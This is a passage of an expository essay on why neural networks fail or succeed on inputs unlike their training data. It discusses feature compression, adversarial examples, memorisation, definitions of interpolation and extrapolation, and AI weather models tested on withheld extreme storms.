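His argument doesn't require the network to use few features. The code in the story is full of conditions and parameters, and he describes real networks as having millions of parameters and thousands of checks. He worries that these features are the wrong ones, and a network could use ten thousand directions of variation and still fail for that reason.

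### Compressed layers and spare weights

Pope and colleagues cite older evidence that networks compress their inputs. In 2019, Ansuini and others found that the intrinsic dimension of a network's features falls in its late layers, and that networks with lower-dimensional features tend to perform better. The fall is unsurprising in a classifier, because its last layer has to discard almost everything about a photograph of a dog, including the background, to produce the word "dog".

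Compression is a problem only if the network discards information needed in a later situation. The number of remaining dimensions doesn't show whether that has happened. For example, ten numbers that include whether anything connects the dog to the person would be more useful to a self-driving car than a thousand numbers describing fur.

In 2018, Chunyuan Li and colleagues trained a network of about 200,000 weights on MNIST by adjusting only 750 numbers, each of which moved all the weights together in a fixed random pattern. The network still reached 90 percent of its normal performance. This result measures how much freedom training needs to find a solution. It doesn't support the four-step argument, because the network still used all 200,000 weights and the function they computed could depend on every pixel.

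### What adversarial examples reveal

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a network give a wrong answer, usually by changing many pixels by amounts too small to notice. Researchers have known about this weakness for over a decade and still disagree about its cause. One group at the University of Iowa attributes it to networks using too few features. If they are right, adversarial examples are direct evidence that networks learn low-dimensional solutions.

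The hypothesis goes back to *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2019), which argued that any classifier that compresses its input will be fragile. *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gave the hypothesis a mathematical form and appeared at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, in 2026. The University of Iowa's announcement (2026) called networks "fundamentally limited when it comes to high-dimensional data" and quoted Ziqing Lu, a lead author, as saying that a trained network was "effectively only looking at a small subset of meaningful features."

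Their simplest theorem is about d training points, each a list of d random numbers with its own label. Any two points are about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that uses the label of the nearest training point makes no mistake until a training input is moved about half that distance. With d = 10,000, each point is about 100 units from the origin, and the classifier is correct for changes of up to about 71 units.

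A linear network that scores 1 for the right label and 0 for all the others tolerates much smaller changes to its input. Its score for a given label must be zero at the other 9,999 training points, and in 10,000 dimensions only one direction is perpendicular to all of them. The score can depend only on that direction, along which the labelled point extends about 1 unit of its total length of 100. A change of about 2 units is enough to swap two labels, and this distance does not grow with the number of dimensions, d. The network's tolerance is therefore on the order of 1/√d of the best possible.

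This is a real case of a low-dimensional solution. In the proof, it arises because the network must perfectly fit exactly as many points as it has dimensions, which uses up every direction but one. Gao and colleagues extend the result to data sets with exponentially many points and, under an approximation that holds close to a given input, to nonlinear networks. They leave more general data, architectures and training methods to future work.

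Their experiments are small. In one, they trained linear networks on 12-dimensional data and collected 18 runs that fitted the training set and matched the theorem's assumptions. On average, a change 36 percent as large as the ideal classifier's tolerance was enough to flip an answer. The predicted figure was 33 percent. They also tested five images of handwritten sevens, erasing part of each until the network classified it as a 1 and taking half the size of that change as the ideal tolerance. Changes of between 25 and 82 percent of that tolerance were enough to flip the network's answer. The theory predicted these figures well for four of the images and badly for the fifth.

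For ImageNet, they compared four photographs of English springers with the closest photographs of Afghan hounds. Changes of 3 to 4 percent of the distance between the two pictures fooled a large network. Along the line from one picture to the other, the direction in which the network was most sensitive was nearly perpendicular to the line, with cosines mostly below 0.01. But two random directions in a space of that size would typically have a cosine of about 0.002. A low cosine shows that the network doesn't compare dogs by subtracting their pixels. No good classifier would do that, so the low cosine is weak evidence that the network uses few features.

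Other results suggest that compression is not the whole cause. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that many standard networks are vulnerable when their weights are still random, before training has compressed anything, and that this vulnerability grows with image size. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) derives limits on robustness for every possible classifier, assuming that a smooth process generates the data. If this result is right, even a system of hand-written rules would have some fragility.

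There is also evidence that ordinary networks use more features than people do. *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* (2020) broke images into layers, from coarse patterns that account for most of a picture to faint ones that add detail. It found that normally trained networks were sensitive to the faint layers, while networks trained on adversarial examples relied more on the coarse ones.

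*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, describes an experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. In the essay's example, they imperceptibly alter pictures of birds until a network classifies them as bicycles, then label them "bicycle". They do the reverse with pictures of bicycles. A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled pictures does well on normal photographs of birds and bicycles, so the imperceptible patterns must carry real information about the classes. These patterns are shortcuts of a sort, but there are a great many of them.

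A newer explanation also uses dimensions but almost reverses the Iowa group's account. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the dimension of the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one class. They started from random static, adjusted the pixels until the network assigned "cat" at least 90 percent confidence, and repeated this many times to see how widely the resulting images spread. For small images with 3,072 pixel values, the set had about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of one class had about 10 on the same measure. The network classified nearly 95 percent of ordinary test images correctly, but none of them when they were adversarially altered.

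Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the set of images that a network classifies as cats fills so much of image space that every other image is close to it. Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets were harder to fool, though even the best networks had sets far larger than the human equivalent. On this account, networks are fragile because their categories have too many dimensions.

The two accounts may describe the same thing. A rule that checks 12 directions and ignores the other 3,060 would accept a set with about 3,060 dimensions, so a function that uses few directions produces huge categories. But a function that reacts to every pixel also produces huge categories if a slight change to random static always triggers it. The searches started from static, which already fills all 3,072 dimensions, and stopped as soon as the network's confidence was high. The high figure therefore shows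 how little the static had to change, but it can't be used to determine how many directions the network was using.

Adversarial examples also don't show how often a network will fail on the road, because an attacker searches for the most damaging direction and rare events aren't selected that way. Gao and colleagues calculate that a network tolerates random disturbances about √d times as large as the worst ones. Their results are more useful as evidence about what networks learn, though they don't establish how many directions networks learn.

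### Networks remember rare examples

Large networks routinely fit nearly every training example, including strange ones and ones with wrong labels. To fit these, a network must respond to whatever makes each one different, which it could not do if it kept only a few broad patterns.

Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that this is often the best thing a learner can do when its data have a long tail. If there are 10,000 equally common types of situation and a data set has 10,000 examples, about 3,700 types will turn up exactly once, another 3,700 won't turn up at all, and the remaining 2,600 will turn up more than once. A learner that treats anything it has seen only once as noise is prepared for 26 percent of future events, compared with 63 percent for one that remembers its single examples and can recognise other situations of the same type.

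He and Chiyuan Zhang tested the idea by training many networks on random subsets of the same images. This let them find the images that a network got right only if they were in its training set. Removing those images from training reduced accuracy on new images more than removing the same number at random. They could often match a memorised image to a very similar test image, such as an unusual view of the same kind of object, that the network got wrong if the memorised image was left out of training.

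These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that training discards everything except a few common features. But they don't show that a network can handle the 3,700 types that never appeared, and memorising one example helps with another only if the network treats the two as similar.

### What the argument needs

The critics' third step says that when an event depends on other variables, nothing the network has learned governs its output. This step doesn't depend on whether the data have 26 dimensions or 97, or on how many numbers the last layer holds. A network can depend on thousands of directions and still fail. The argument needs a variable that matters to the answer but whose effect the training data never determined, like x₂ in the model of the car.

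Broad pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large, varied collection of data, makes such variables less common. Dogs, cables and postures vary in a collection of internet images even if they never vary in a set of driving videos. This seems to change which features networks use. When tested on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, earlier image networks relied heavily on texture. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes results in which a very large model, ViT-22B, went by shape 87 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for people. The commenter suspects that researchers deliberately corrected the bias, so the improvement may not have come from size alone.

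Pretraining on a massive, varied data set taught CLIP, a model that matches images with text, a great deal about photographs, but it did not teach it to rule out most other images. Salvatore and colleagues repeated their measurements on CLIP. Real photographs typically score about 0.3 for a vague description such as "an image of a cat", and static scores about 0.25. By adjusting static, the researchers could produce images that scored above 0.6. The set of such images had more than 135,000 of a possible 150,528 dimensions, and it was just as large for a meaningless string of letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

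A network that can detect cables may still not have learned how they should affect its driving. Suppose pretraining has given the car's network two internal features, h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, and the network now learns to drive from data without cables. The weight that connects h₂ to the speed gets a gradient of zero, as before, so a cable's effect on the speed remains whatever it was at the start of this training.

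Now suppose that pretraining has instead produced a single feature for how safe it is to proceed, h = x₁ − 5x₂. In the driving data, h always equals x₁, so the network learns to set the speed equal to h. When the first cable appears with x₁ = 3, h falls to −2, and so does the speed. The network responds correctly to a variable that never changed in its driving data. In Koopman's case, a network would need some feature that responds to a taut leash as it does to a fence, so that what it had learned about fences would apply to the leash.

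In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) examine whether networks form shared features like this. They challenge the assumption that better performance must mean better internal organisation. They hypothesise that conventional training tends to split a single concept into disconnected pieces that work in different contexts, and to tangle those pieces with unrelated ones, and they compare the result to a program full of copied and pasted code. They expect the problem to be worst where training data are sparse, because a principle learned in one place may not be available in another.

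Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from very small networks, each of which draws one picture by turning a point's coordinates into a colour. Some came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which pictures evolved without a fixed goal. The researchers trained others by gradient descent to draw exactly the same pictures, including a skull. Each inner unit can be displayed as an image, so they could see how the networks built up the skull. The evolved network had orderly parts, and changing its weights varied the picture in sensible ways. The trained network drew the same skull, but its parts were jumbled.

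This shows that a network can give the right output on every test and still lack the structure that would help it with something new. It doesn't show how common the problem is in large models. Kumar and colleagues offer their networks as an analogy for large models, and stress that gradient descent need not always have this effect. A network that has to draw one skull also gains little from sharing features, whereas a model that learns thousands of tasks may gain more.

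So the second step is wrong if it means that trained networks depend on only a few variables. Large networks respond to faint patterns, memorize isolated examples and, with broad enough data, learn features that no driving data set contains. A narrower version of the step is still true, namely that training determines a variable's effect on the answer only if the variable changes in the data for that task or contributes to a feature that does. The effect of any other variable depends on the network's starting weights and design.

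## What a network does with inputs unlike its training data

A network produces an output for any input of the right size, even when the feature that matters never varied in training. Researchers disagree about how good that output can be, partly because they use the words "interpolation" and "extrapolation" in different senses.

### Local and extreme generalisation

Chollet's 2017 Keras blog post *The limitations of deep learning* gives a well-known explanation of why networks fail on novel inputs. It compares a trained network to a person uncrumpling a ball of paper, where the ball is the data manifold and each layer smooths it out a little. Every step is continuous, so a new input that lies on the paper close to known examples gets an output close to theirs. Chollet calls this local generalisation. It requires a dense covering of examples, and he expects outputs to stop making sense soon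 after inputs leave the covered region.

He contrasts this with extreme generalisation, the ability to handle situations unlike any experienced before with little or no new data. A network learning to land a rocket on the moon by trial and error might need millions of launches, whereas people needed only a few because they worked out the physics.

*Deep Learning with Python*, his textbook, adds an intermediate level called broad generalisation, which means coping with situations nobody anticipated within a single domain. His example is a self-driving car that can safely deal with anything it meets, so on his scale driving requires less generalisation than the moon landing. Networks can cope with "known unknowns", such as new camera angles on pets, if the training data include many examples of that kind of variation. But a network trained on ImageNet falls short of even broad generalisation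 when it classifies a leopard-print sofa as a leopard.

Language models now write software from plain descriptions, although Chollet wrote in 2017 that programming was out of reach for deep learning "no matter how much data you throw at" it. The textbook still describes a trained network as a static database, but it also describes 2024 as the year everything changed, when systems began to search for solutions or continue training while working on a problem. His objection therefore applies most clearly to a network that has stopped learning and only maps each input to an output.

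### Two meanings of interpolation

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, disputed the idea that networks succeed by interpolating. By their definition, a network interpolates when a new input lies inside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents that contains every training point. For points on a page, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already used this definition and noted that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when new inputs come from the training distribution.

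A point falls outside the hull if it is more extreme than all the training points in just one direction, and a space of many dimensions has a great many directions. For points spread evenly through a ball of d dimensions, the number of training points needed to make interpolation likely is about:

N ≈ 2^(d/2) / d

The formula is exact only in the limit of large d, but it shows how fast the required number of points grows, from about 50 for 20 dimensions to 670,000 for 50 and 11 trillion for 100.

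Balestriero and his co-authors found the same pattern in real images. They passed ImageNet pictures through a trained network that describes each one with 512 numbers. When they used only ten of those numbers, chosen at random, 90 percent of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 20 numbers the share fell to 26 percent, and with 30 it fell to 1 percent. Networks still do well on test images outside the hull, so the researchers concluded that being inside it is a poor indicator of how well a network will perform.

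This does not refute Chollet, who defines interpolation differently. Suppose a thousand training points are evenly spaced around a circle. The circle is a one-dimensional manifold, and any new point on it is very close to a training point. But the hull of the training points is a polygon with a thousand corners, so the new point is outside the hull unless it falls exactly on a corner. Such a point counts as interpolation under Chollet's definition but extrapolation under the hull definition.

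An input inside the hull can also be unfamiliar, like Koopman's damp road, which is halfway between dry and wet. Whether an input is inside the hull depends on how the designers encode it. In Marcus's copying experiment, 13 would be between two training examples, 12 and 14, if the input were a single number. But in binary, 13 ends in 1 and every training example ended in 0, so it is outside the hull.

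In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied to Balestriero and colleagues by testing hull membership in a space with fewer dimensions. He used an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs them, to find the few dimensions underlying the activity in a classifier's last hidden layer. Most test samples were inside the training hull in that space, so the classifiers were interpolating by the hull definition. But he also found that hull membership did not seem to be the relevant criterion.

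Neither definition is enough to predict how a network will respond to Koopman's dog. That depends partly on whether anything in its training determined the right response to a taut leash.

### What universal approximation guarantees

Defenders of neural networks sometimes appeal to the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and Kurt Hornik proved in versions published in 1989 and 1991. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) gives a standard statement of it. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region K, and any margin of error ε above zero. Then there is a network g for which:

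|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in K

The theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that gradient descent will find it. It also covers only the region K, though K can be very large. For example, some network computes x² to within a millionth everywhere between −1,000 and 1,000. But if the training data run only from 0 to 3, other networks fit them just as well and give completely different outputs beyond 3.

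A small example makes this concrete. Many modern networks use a unit called a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, or max(0, z). A network of such units computes a function made of straight pieces. This one fits x² at 0, 1, 2 and 3:

f(x) = max(0, x) + 2·max(0, x − 1) + 2·max(0, x − 2)

The network correctly outputs 0, 1, 4 and 9 at those four points. All three units are active beyond x = 2, so the slope stays at 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 from there on. At x = 10 the network outputs 9 + 5 × 7 = 44 instead of 100, and at x = 100 it outputs 494 instead of 10,000.

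More data between 0 and 3 would hardly help. With an example at every half unit, the last piece has a slope of 5.5 and the output at 10 is 47.5. With unlimited examples, the slope approaches 6, the slope of x² at 3, and the output approaches 51. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes the same effect in networks trained on x² between −3 and 3. Extra data improved the placement of the pieces inside that range, but still nothing limited how far the outermost pieces extended beyond it.

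Suppose the network has a fourth unit, 8·max(0, x − 3). This unit outputs zero at all four training points, so the fit is still perfect, but the network's output at 10 becomes 100. If the weight were −8 instead of 8, the output would be −12. Training cannot determine this weight, for the same reason that it could not determine the weight for the cable in the driving model.

The data do not establish that 100 is right. The curve x² − x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)/90 also passes through all four data points, and it equals 44 at x = 10. Anyone who prefers 100 is assuming that the simpler formula produced the data.

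### How trained networks extrapolate

A ReLU network's output must eventually follow a straight line, but it could keep bending far beyond the training data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether trained networks do this. They trained ReLU networks of various sizes on curved functions, then fitted straight lines to the outputs beyond the training range, along directions away from the origin. The lines always explained more than 99 percent of the variation. They also proved that, for very wide two-layer networks, the slope approaches its final value at a rate of 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin.

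The networks therefore failed outside their training data on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They did well on linear functions, but only when the training data covered every direction. Errors were much larger when one input had stayed constant throughout training, as with the cable. Xu and colleagues give the example of an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts. A network trained on such a collection may extrapolate wrongly when given a combination of features that the collection lacks.

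Networks often fail on only some of the inputs that differ from their training data. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reports on a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on printed ones. The network classified 0 to 5 and 8 fairly accurately but did poorly on 6, 7 and 9. According to the paper, extrapolation fails when an input depends on feature directions that the training data did not cover.

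Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found instead that the outputs of networks that process images and text tended to drift towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was roughly the best single output for a network that ignores its input. For a classifier, that output is the frequency of each class in the training data, so the drift usually makes the classifier less confident.

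The experiments covered eight data sets, three ways of measuring error, and both convolutional networks and transformers, the design behind large language models. To measure how unusual a test set was, the researchers trained a simple model to distinguish it from the training data. The more easily that model could tell the two apart, the closer the network's outputs generally were to the constant.

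The cause seems to be in the later layers, whose weights respond mainly to a few directions that the training data occupy. Unfamiliar inputs line up less well with these directions, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the thresholds, which are the same for every input, dominate the output. Kang and colleagues calculated what a network would output if a late layer received no signal, and the result was close to the constant.

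This is compatible with straight-line continuation because the two studies tested different kinds of input. Xu and colleagues studied what happens as the input numbers grow. Kang and colleagues mostly used pictures that were blurred, noisy or rotated, or that showed familiar objects in a new style, and the pixel values of such pictures stay within the normal range.

Adversarial examples were an exception and pushed the outputs away from the constant. Scattered noise did the same when the network estimated age from pictures of faces, although blurring the same pictures had the usual effect. The noise made the network predict higher ages, possibly because the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

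Designers can make the drift useful. Suppose a system earns 1 point for classifying an image correctly, loses 4 for a mistake and gets 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points on average, so a system with no information should abstain. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the points for each choice and found that they abstained more often as the images became less like the training data. Ordinary classifiers almost never abstained, because none of their training images are labeled "abstain".

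In a car, the constant might be the average speed in the training data, which would be a dangerous default. Koopman's scene may not cause any drift, because everything in it looks normal except the dog's posture. The drift qualifies the critics' third step, because the constant does come from the training data, although it contains no information about the new event.

### When extrapolation is possible

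Infinitely many functions fit any finite set of data and differ elsewhere, so any proof that a method extrapolates must assume something about the right function. In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) consider only functions with explicit formulas and prefer those that satisfy simpler differential equations, which relate a function to its own rates of change. On this view, a model needs several different kinds of building blocks. If all its blocks satisfy the same linear differential equation, some smooth functions fit the data almost perfectly but differ greatly from the model's predictions.

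They also prove that networks made of squashing units, such as tanh or the sigmoid, level off to a constant exponentially fast outside their training range. To get more varied behavior there, they combined small networks of different depths. This reduced the average squared error outside the training range from 1.172 to 0.082 for a sine wave and from 0.218 to 0.149 for a quadratic. For tanh itself, which levels off as the standard network does, the error rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076.

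On real electricity data, the new design cut the error by 23 percent over the shortest forecasting window but by only 1 percent over the longest. Dakhmouche and Gorji built it from sigmoid units too, so by their theorem it must eventually level off, and its advantage can last only for a limited distance beyond the data.

Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) prove a more hopeful result in *Into the danger zone*. For one class of functions, the error outside the training region also shrinks towards zero as the training data grow, even when the test inputs are very different. The usual guarantees limit the error on unfamiliar inputs to the error on familiar ones plus a penalty for the difference between the two distributions, and more data reduce the error on familiar inputs but not the penalty.

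These functions are holomorphic, which means so smooth that their values in a small region determine how they continue. A curve that follows x² up to 3 and then runs straight is not holomorphic, so the assumption rules it out. In the simplest version of the result, every variable ranges from −1 to 1 in training and over a somewhat wider interval in testing. Leaving out logarithmic factors and noise, the error from m examples is at most proportional to:

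m^(1 − 1/p)

The number p lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the influence of successive variables fades faster. If p is ½, doubling the data roughly halves the error. When the influence fades fast enough, the test range can grow without limit from one variable to the next, which the paper calls a "blessing of high dimensionality". In experiments, two networks, one estimating the weight of an aircraft wing and the other modelling fluid flow, kept improving outside their training distributions as the data grew, though more slowly than inside them.

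Adcock and colleagues acknowledge that holomorphy is a strong assumption, and that their proofs use handcrafted networks that do no better than the polynomials they imitate. The assumption fits many equations in physics but fits driving less well, because noticing a cable can abruptly change the right action from continuing to stopping. Every relevant variable also varies in their training data, so the theorem does not help with a cable that never appeared there.

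### Building in the right structure

Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate much better when their design already contains the difficult part of the task. They studied graph networks, which work on points joined by links, like junctions and roads on a map. A standard method for finding the shortest route from a starting point repeats this step for every junction u:

d_new(u) = minimum over neighbours v of [d_old(v) + w(v, u)]

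Here d is the shortest distance found so far and w is the length of the road from v to u. Ordinary graph networks add up the information from neighbouring points, so their trained parts have to approximate the minimum, which is not a linear function, and these networks failed outside their training data. When the researchers built the minimum into the network, the trained parts only had to learn addition, which is linear, so extending it in a straight line beyond the training data gives correct answers. These networks did well on maps with new structures and road lengths, though less well when the training maps had very few or very many links.

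Changing the inputs can have the same effect. In another experiment, networks trained to predict how objects move under gravity did badly with masses and distances outside the training range. Xu and colleagues then added an input for each pair of objects: the mass of one multiplied by its displacement from the other, divided by the cube of the distance between them. This added no information, since the network already had the masses and positions, but it significantly improved extrapolation. In Chollet's terms, the network didn't need more launches because a person had supplied most of the law of gravity.

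A model of the form w·x² would learn w = 1 from the four points on x² and give exactly 100 at x = 10. Xu and colleagues found that two-layer networks with squaring units extrapolate quadratic functions well, but four-layer ones do not, because squaring repeatedly produces higher powers.

An assumption helps only if it is true. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares the sine function with a polynomial that approximates it over the training range, from −π to π. They differ by at most about 0.007 in that range, but at 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9. If the designers replace the input x with the pair (sin x, cos x), every number maps to a point on a circle that the training data already cover, so extrapolation becomes interpolation. This works perfectly for the sine, but it would give badly wrong answers if the polynomial had produced the data.

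People depend on assumptions as well. Most people would continue 0, 1, 4, 9 with 16, because they learned about square numbers at school. Chollet writes in *Deep Learning with Python* that no intelligence could react to a future that had nothing in common with its past. He thinks people cope because apparently new situations recombine a fairly small number of familiar elements. Somebody from the 17th century who saw a jet plane might describe it as a large, loud metal bird. He also thinks people are born with some basic knowledge about the world.

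A commenter on *The Extrapolation Problem*, an online essay that claims today's networks cannot extrapolate, argues that networks can learn good assumptions from broad pretraining, so engineers do not have to write them by hand. Convolutional networks have a built-in bias towards treating nearby pixels as related. Transformers lack this bias, but the commenter points out that they are still competitive at processing images.

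The same commenter suggests that a network could be trained to extrapolate, with partial data as the input and a likely continuation as the output. A network trained on many sequences could then continue a new one correctly without any change to its weights. But its output would still depend on the sequences it had learned from. If none of them had involved squares, it might not continue 0, 1, 4, 9 with 16.

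## A controlled test with extreme weather

Testing a driving network on situations absent from its training data is hard because nobody knows exactly what a large collection of road video contains. Weather data make this much easier. Learned weather models usually train on about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Researchers can remove every severe storm from ERA5, train a network on the rest, and then test how well it forecasts a severe storm. They can also compare networks with physics-based models, which solve equations of atmospheric motion that hold for record-breaking storms as well as ordinary ones.

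A typical learned model takes in the state of the atmosphere, x, and outputs the state six hours later:

x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t))

Feeding the output back in as the next input 20 times gives a five-day forecast.

### Withholding the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues at the University of Chicago ran this experiment with partners at UC Santa Cruz and New York University, and published it as *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the data. The researchers used Nvidia's FourCastNet, which tracks 20 atmospheric variables, and measured a cyclone's strength by the pressure at its centre in hectopascals (hPa), where lower pressure means a stronger storm.

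They prepared five versions of the data for 1979 to 2015:

- the full set;
- a set without any moment when pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data;
- a set that lost a quarter of its data at random but kept every strong cyclone;
- a set without strong cyclones in the Western Pacific;
- a set without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic.

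They trained five networks on each set, 25 in all. They then tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, their threshold for Category 5. Each network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting conditions.

Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours in 2023, and its pressure fell to about 960 hPa. Almost all the forecasts from networks trained on strong storms went below 970 hPa, though about a day late. The networks trained without strong storms all forecast that Lee would weaken at first and then slowly recover, and none of their five-day forecasts went below 980 hPa. Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hPa, so they predicted less than two-thirds of the actual drop.

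The results for the other storms were similar. When a forecast started a day before the storm passed 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong storms had some skill for about a day, and then the forecast storm nearly stopped strengthening. When it started a day after, they forecast that the storm would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable. The drift back towards values seen in training resembles what Kang and colleagues saw in image networks, and it is dangerous here because nothing in the forecast shows that it is wrong.

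Networks trained without a random quarter of the data did about as well as those trained on the full set, so the shortage of data was not the cause. FourCastNet makes strong storms somewhat too weak however it is trained, but far less so when its training data includes similar storms. The networks trained without strong storms also matched the rest on ordinary weather, on weak cyclones and even on the paths of strong ones, so anyone who checked only those scores would have missed the problem.

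The design may slightly exaggerate the failure. FourCastNet's training uses the two states that follow each example, so Sun and colleagues also had to delete the 12 hours before any storm crossed 988 hPa. A storm at 990 hPa could remain in the data only if it did not cross that threshold in the next 12 hours. A network could reasonably learn from such data that storms stop strengthening at about 988 hPa. A natural record has no such cutoff, because storms become gradually rarer as strength increases, so a naturally unprecedented storm might get a better forecast. But the network clearly had not learned enough physics from weak storms to override the pattern.

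### Storms from another ocean

The training data still included low pressures, because storms outside the tropics often fall below 988 hPa and plenty of them stayed in. Sun and colleagues think these storms didn't help because they work differently from tropical cyclones. Rising moist air and the heat it releases drive a tropical cyclone, and its winds get much stronger as its pressure falls. Outside the tropics, pressure and wind are much less closely linked, and low pressure often comes with light winds. The network responds to the whole state of the atmosphere, so training on storms at 970 hPa outside the tropics did little to prepare it for a tropical cyclone at the same pressure.

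Strong cyclones from another ocean were far more useful. About half of the storms that the researchers had deleted worldwide were in the Western Pacific. Networks that had lost only those storms still forecast strengthening in all 13 Category 5 test storms there, and did about as well as full-data networks on three of them. Networks trained without strong North Atlantic storms also did much better in that ocean than networks trained without any strong storms. Both regional groups still did worse than the full-data networks, possibly because they had fewer strong storms to learn from.

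This surprised the researchers. The inputs implicitly contain location, so a network could have learned that strong storms never happen in the Western Pacific. In an article for SIAM News, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that it instead learned structures shared between regions, probably in a low-dimensional representation. If so, the network coped because it ignored some of the variation in the input, which is the opposite of what the critics would expect.

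The network could put a familiar kind of storm in a new place, but it could not produce a strength it had never seen in that kind of storm. Sun and colleagues call the first ability "translocation" in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (2025), a study of the storm that hit Dubai in April 2024. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, report a peak of 259.5 mm in 24 hours, reportedly a national record, and 144 mm at Dubai Airport, or a year and a half's worth of rain. GraphCast, a network from Google DeepMind, predicted the rainfall well, apparently because similar storms had occurred elsewhere.

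### Record heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested the networks GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi without deleting any data. It counted a 2020 value as a record if it fell outside the 1979–2017 range for that place and calendar month. The 2020 data contained 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can produce many records because each grid cell counts separately.

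The networks mostly had smaller errors than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model, across all weather, but HRES was better on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly every forecast length. The networks also predicted too few records, and the amount by which their forecasts fell short grew almost linearly with how far a record went beyond the old one. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks have a structural problem with extrapolation.

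A perfect forecast of the average would show the same pattern. These networks output a single value and train largely on squared error, which is lowest when they predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the old record is 40°C, and the best possible forecast for a certain kind of day is an average of 38°C with a standard deviation of 2°C. About 16 percent of such days break the record, and their temperatures average about 41.1°C, so a forecast of 38°C is 3.1°C too low. On days that beat the record by at least 2°C, it is about 4.7°C too low. The error grows with the margin, even though no other single forecast would have a lower expected squared error.

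HRES is a single simulation of what might happen, so its forecasts do not shrink towards the average in this way. That helps it when only the days with records are scored. Zhang and colleagues knew about this problem and ran other checks, including one on cases where both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record, and HRES still did better.

Zhang then co-wrote a paper that makes the result look less settled. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied several scores to the same forecasts. HRES tended to do better on scores that count only observed records, and networks generally did better on scores that also penalise false alarms. The networks missed more records, and HRES raised more false alarms. But one of the scores that favours networks penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss, so it isn't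 neutral either. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated every model's forecasts in the same way before scoring them, and found that GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative about extremes in most settings.

Newer networks produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts that gives a probability for each outcome. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these networks with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. One measure was the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if the record happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and both misses and false alarms raise it.

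| Ensemble | Heat records above every forecast in the ensemble | Records observed per record forecast, three days ahead | Improvement in Brier score over the physics-based ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | 1.48 | – |
| Physics-based, with statistical correction | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| WeatherNext 2 (network) | 9–17% | 0.97 | 24% |
| WeatherGen (network) | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 | 21% |

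The corrected physics-based forecasts missed as few records as the networks did, but they predicted too many records, while the networks predicted about the right number. Measurements from weather stations confirmed the ranking.

In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) raised the threshold step by step beyond the old records and compared four ensemble networks with the same physics-based ensemble. With ERA5 as the truth, the networks forecast heat and cold better at nearly every margin and forecast length. Their lead on heat grew with the margin, partly because the physics-based ensemble predicted too many extreme records. On wind, their lead shrank at larger margins and in longer forecasts.

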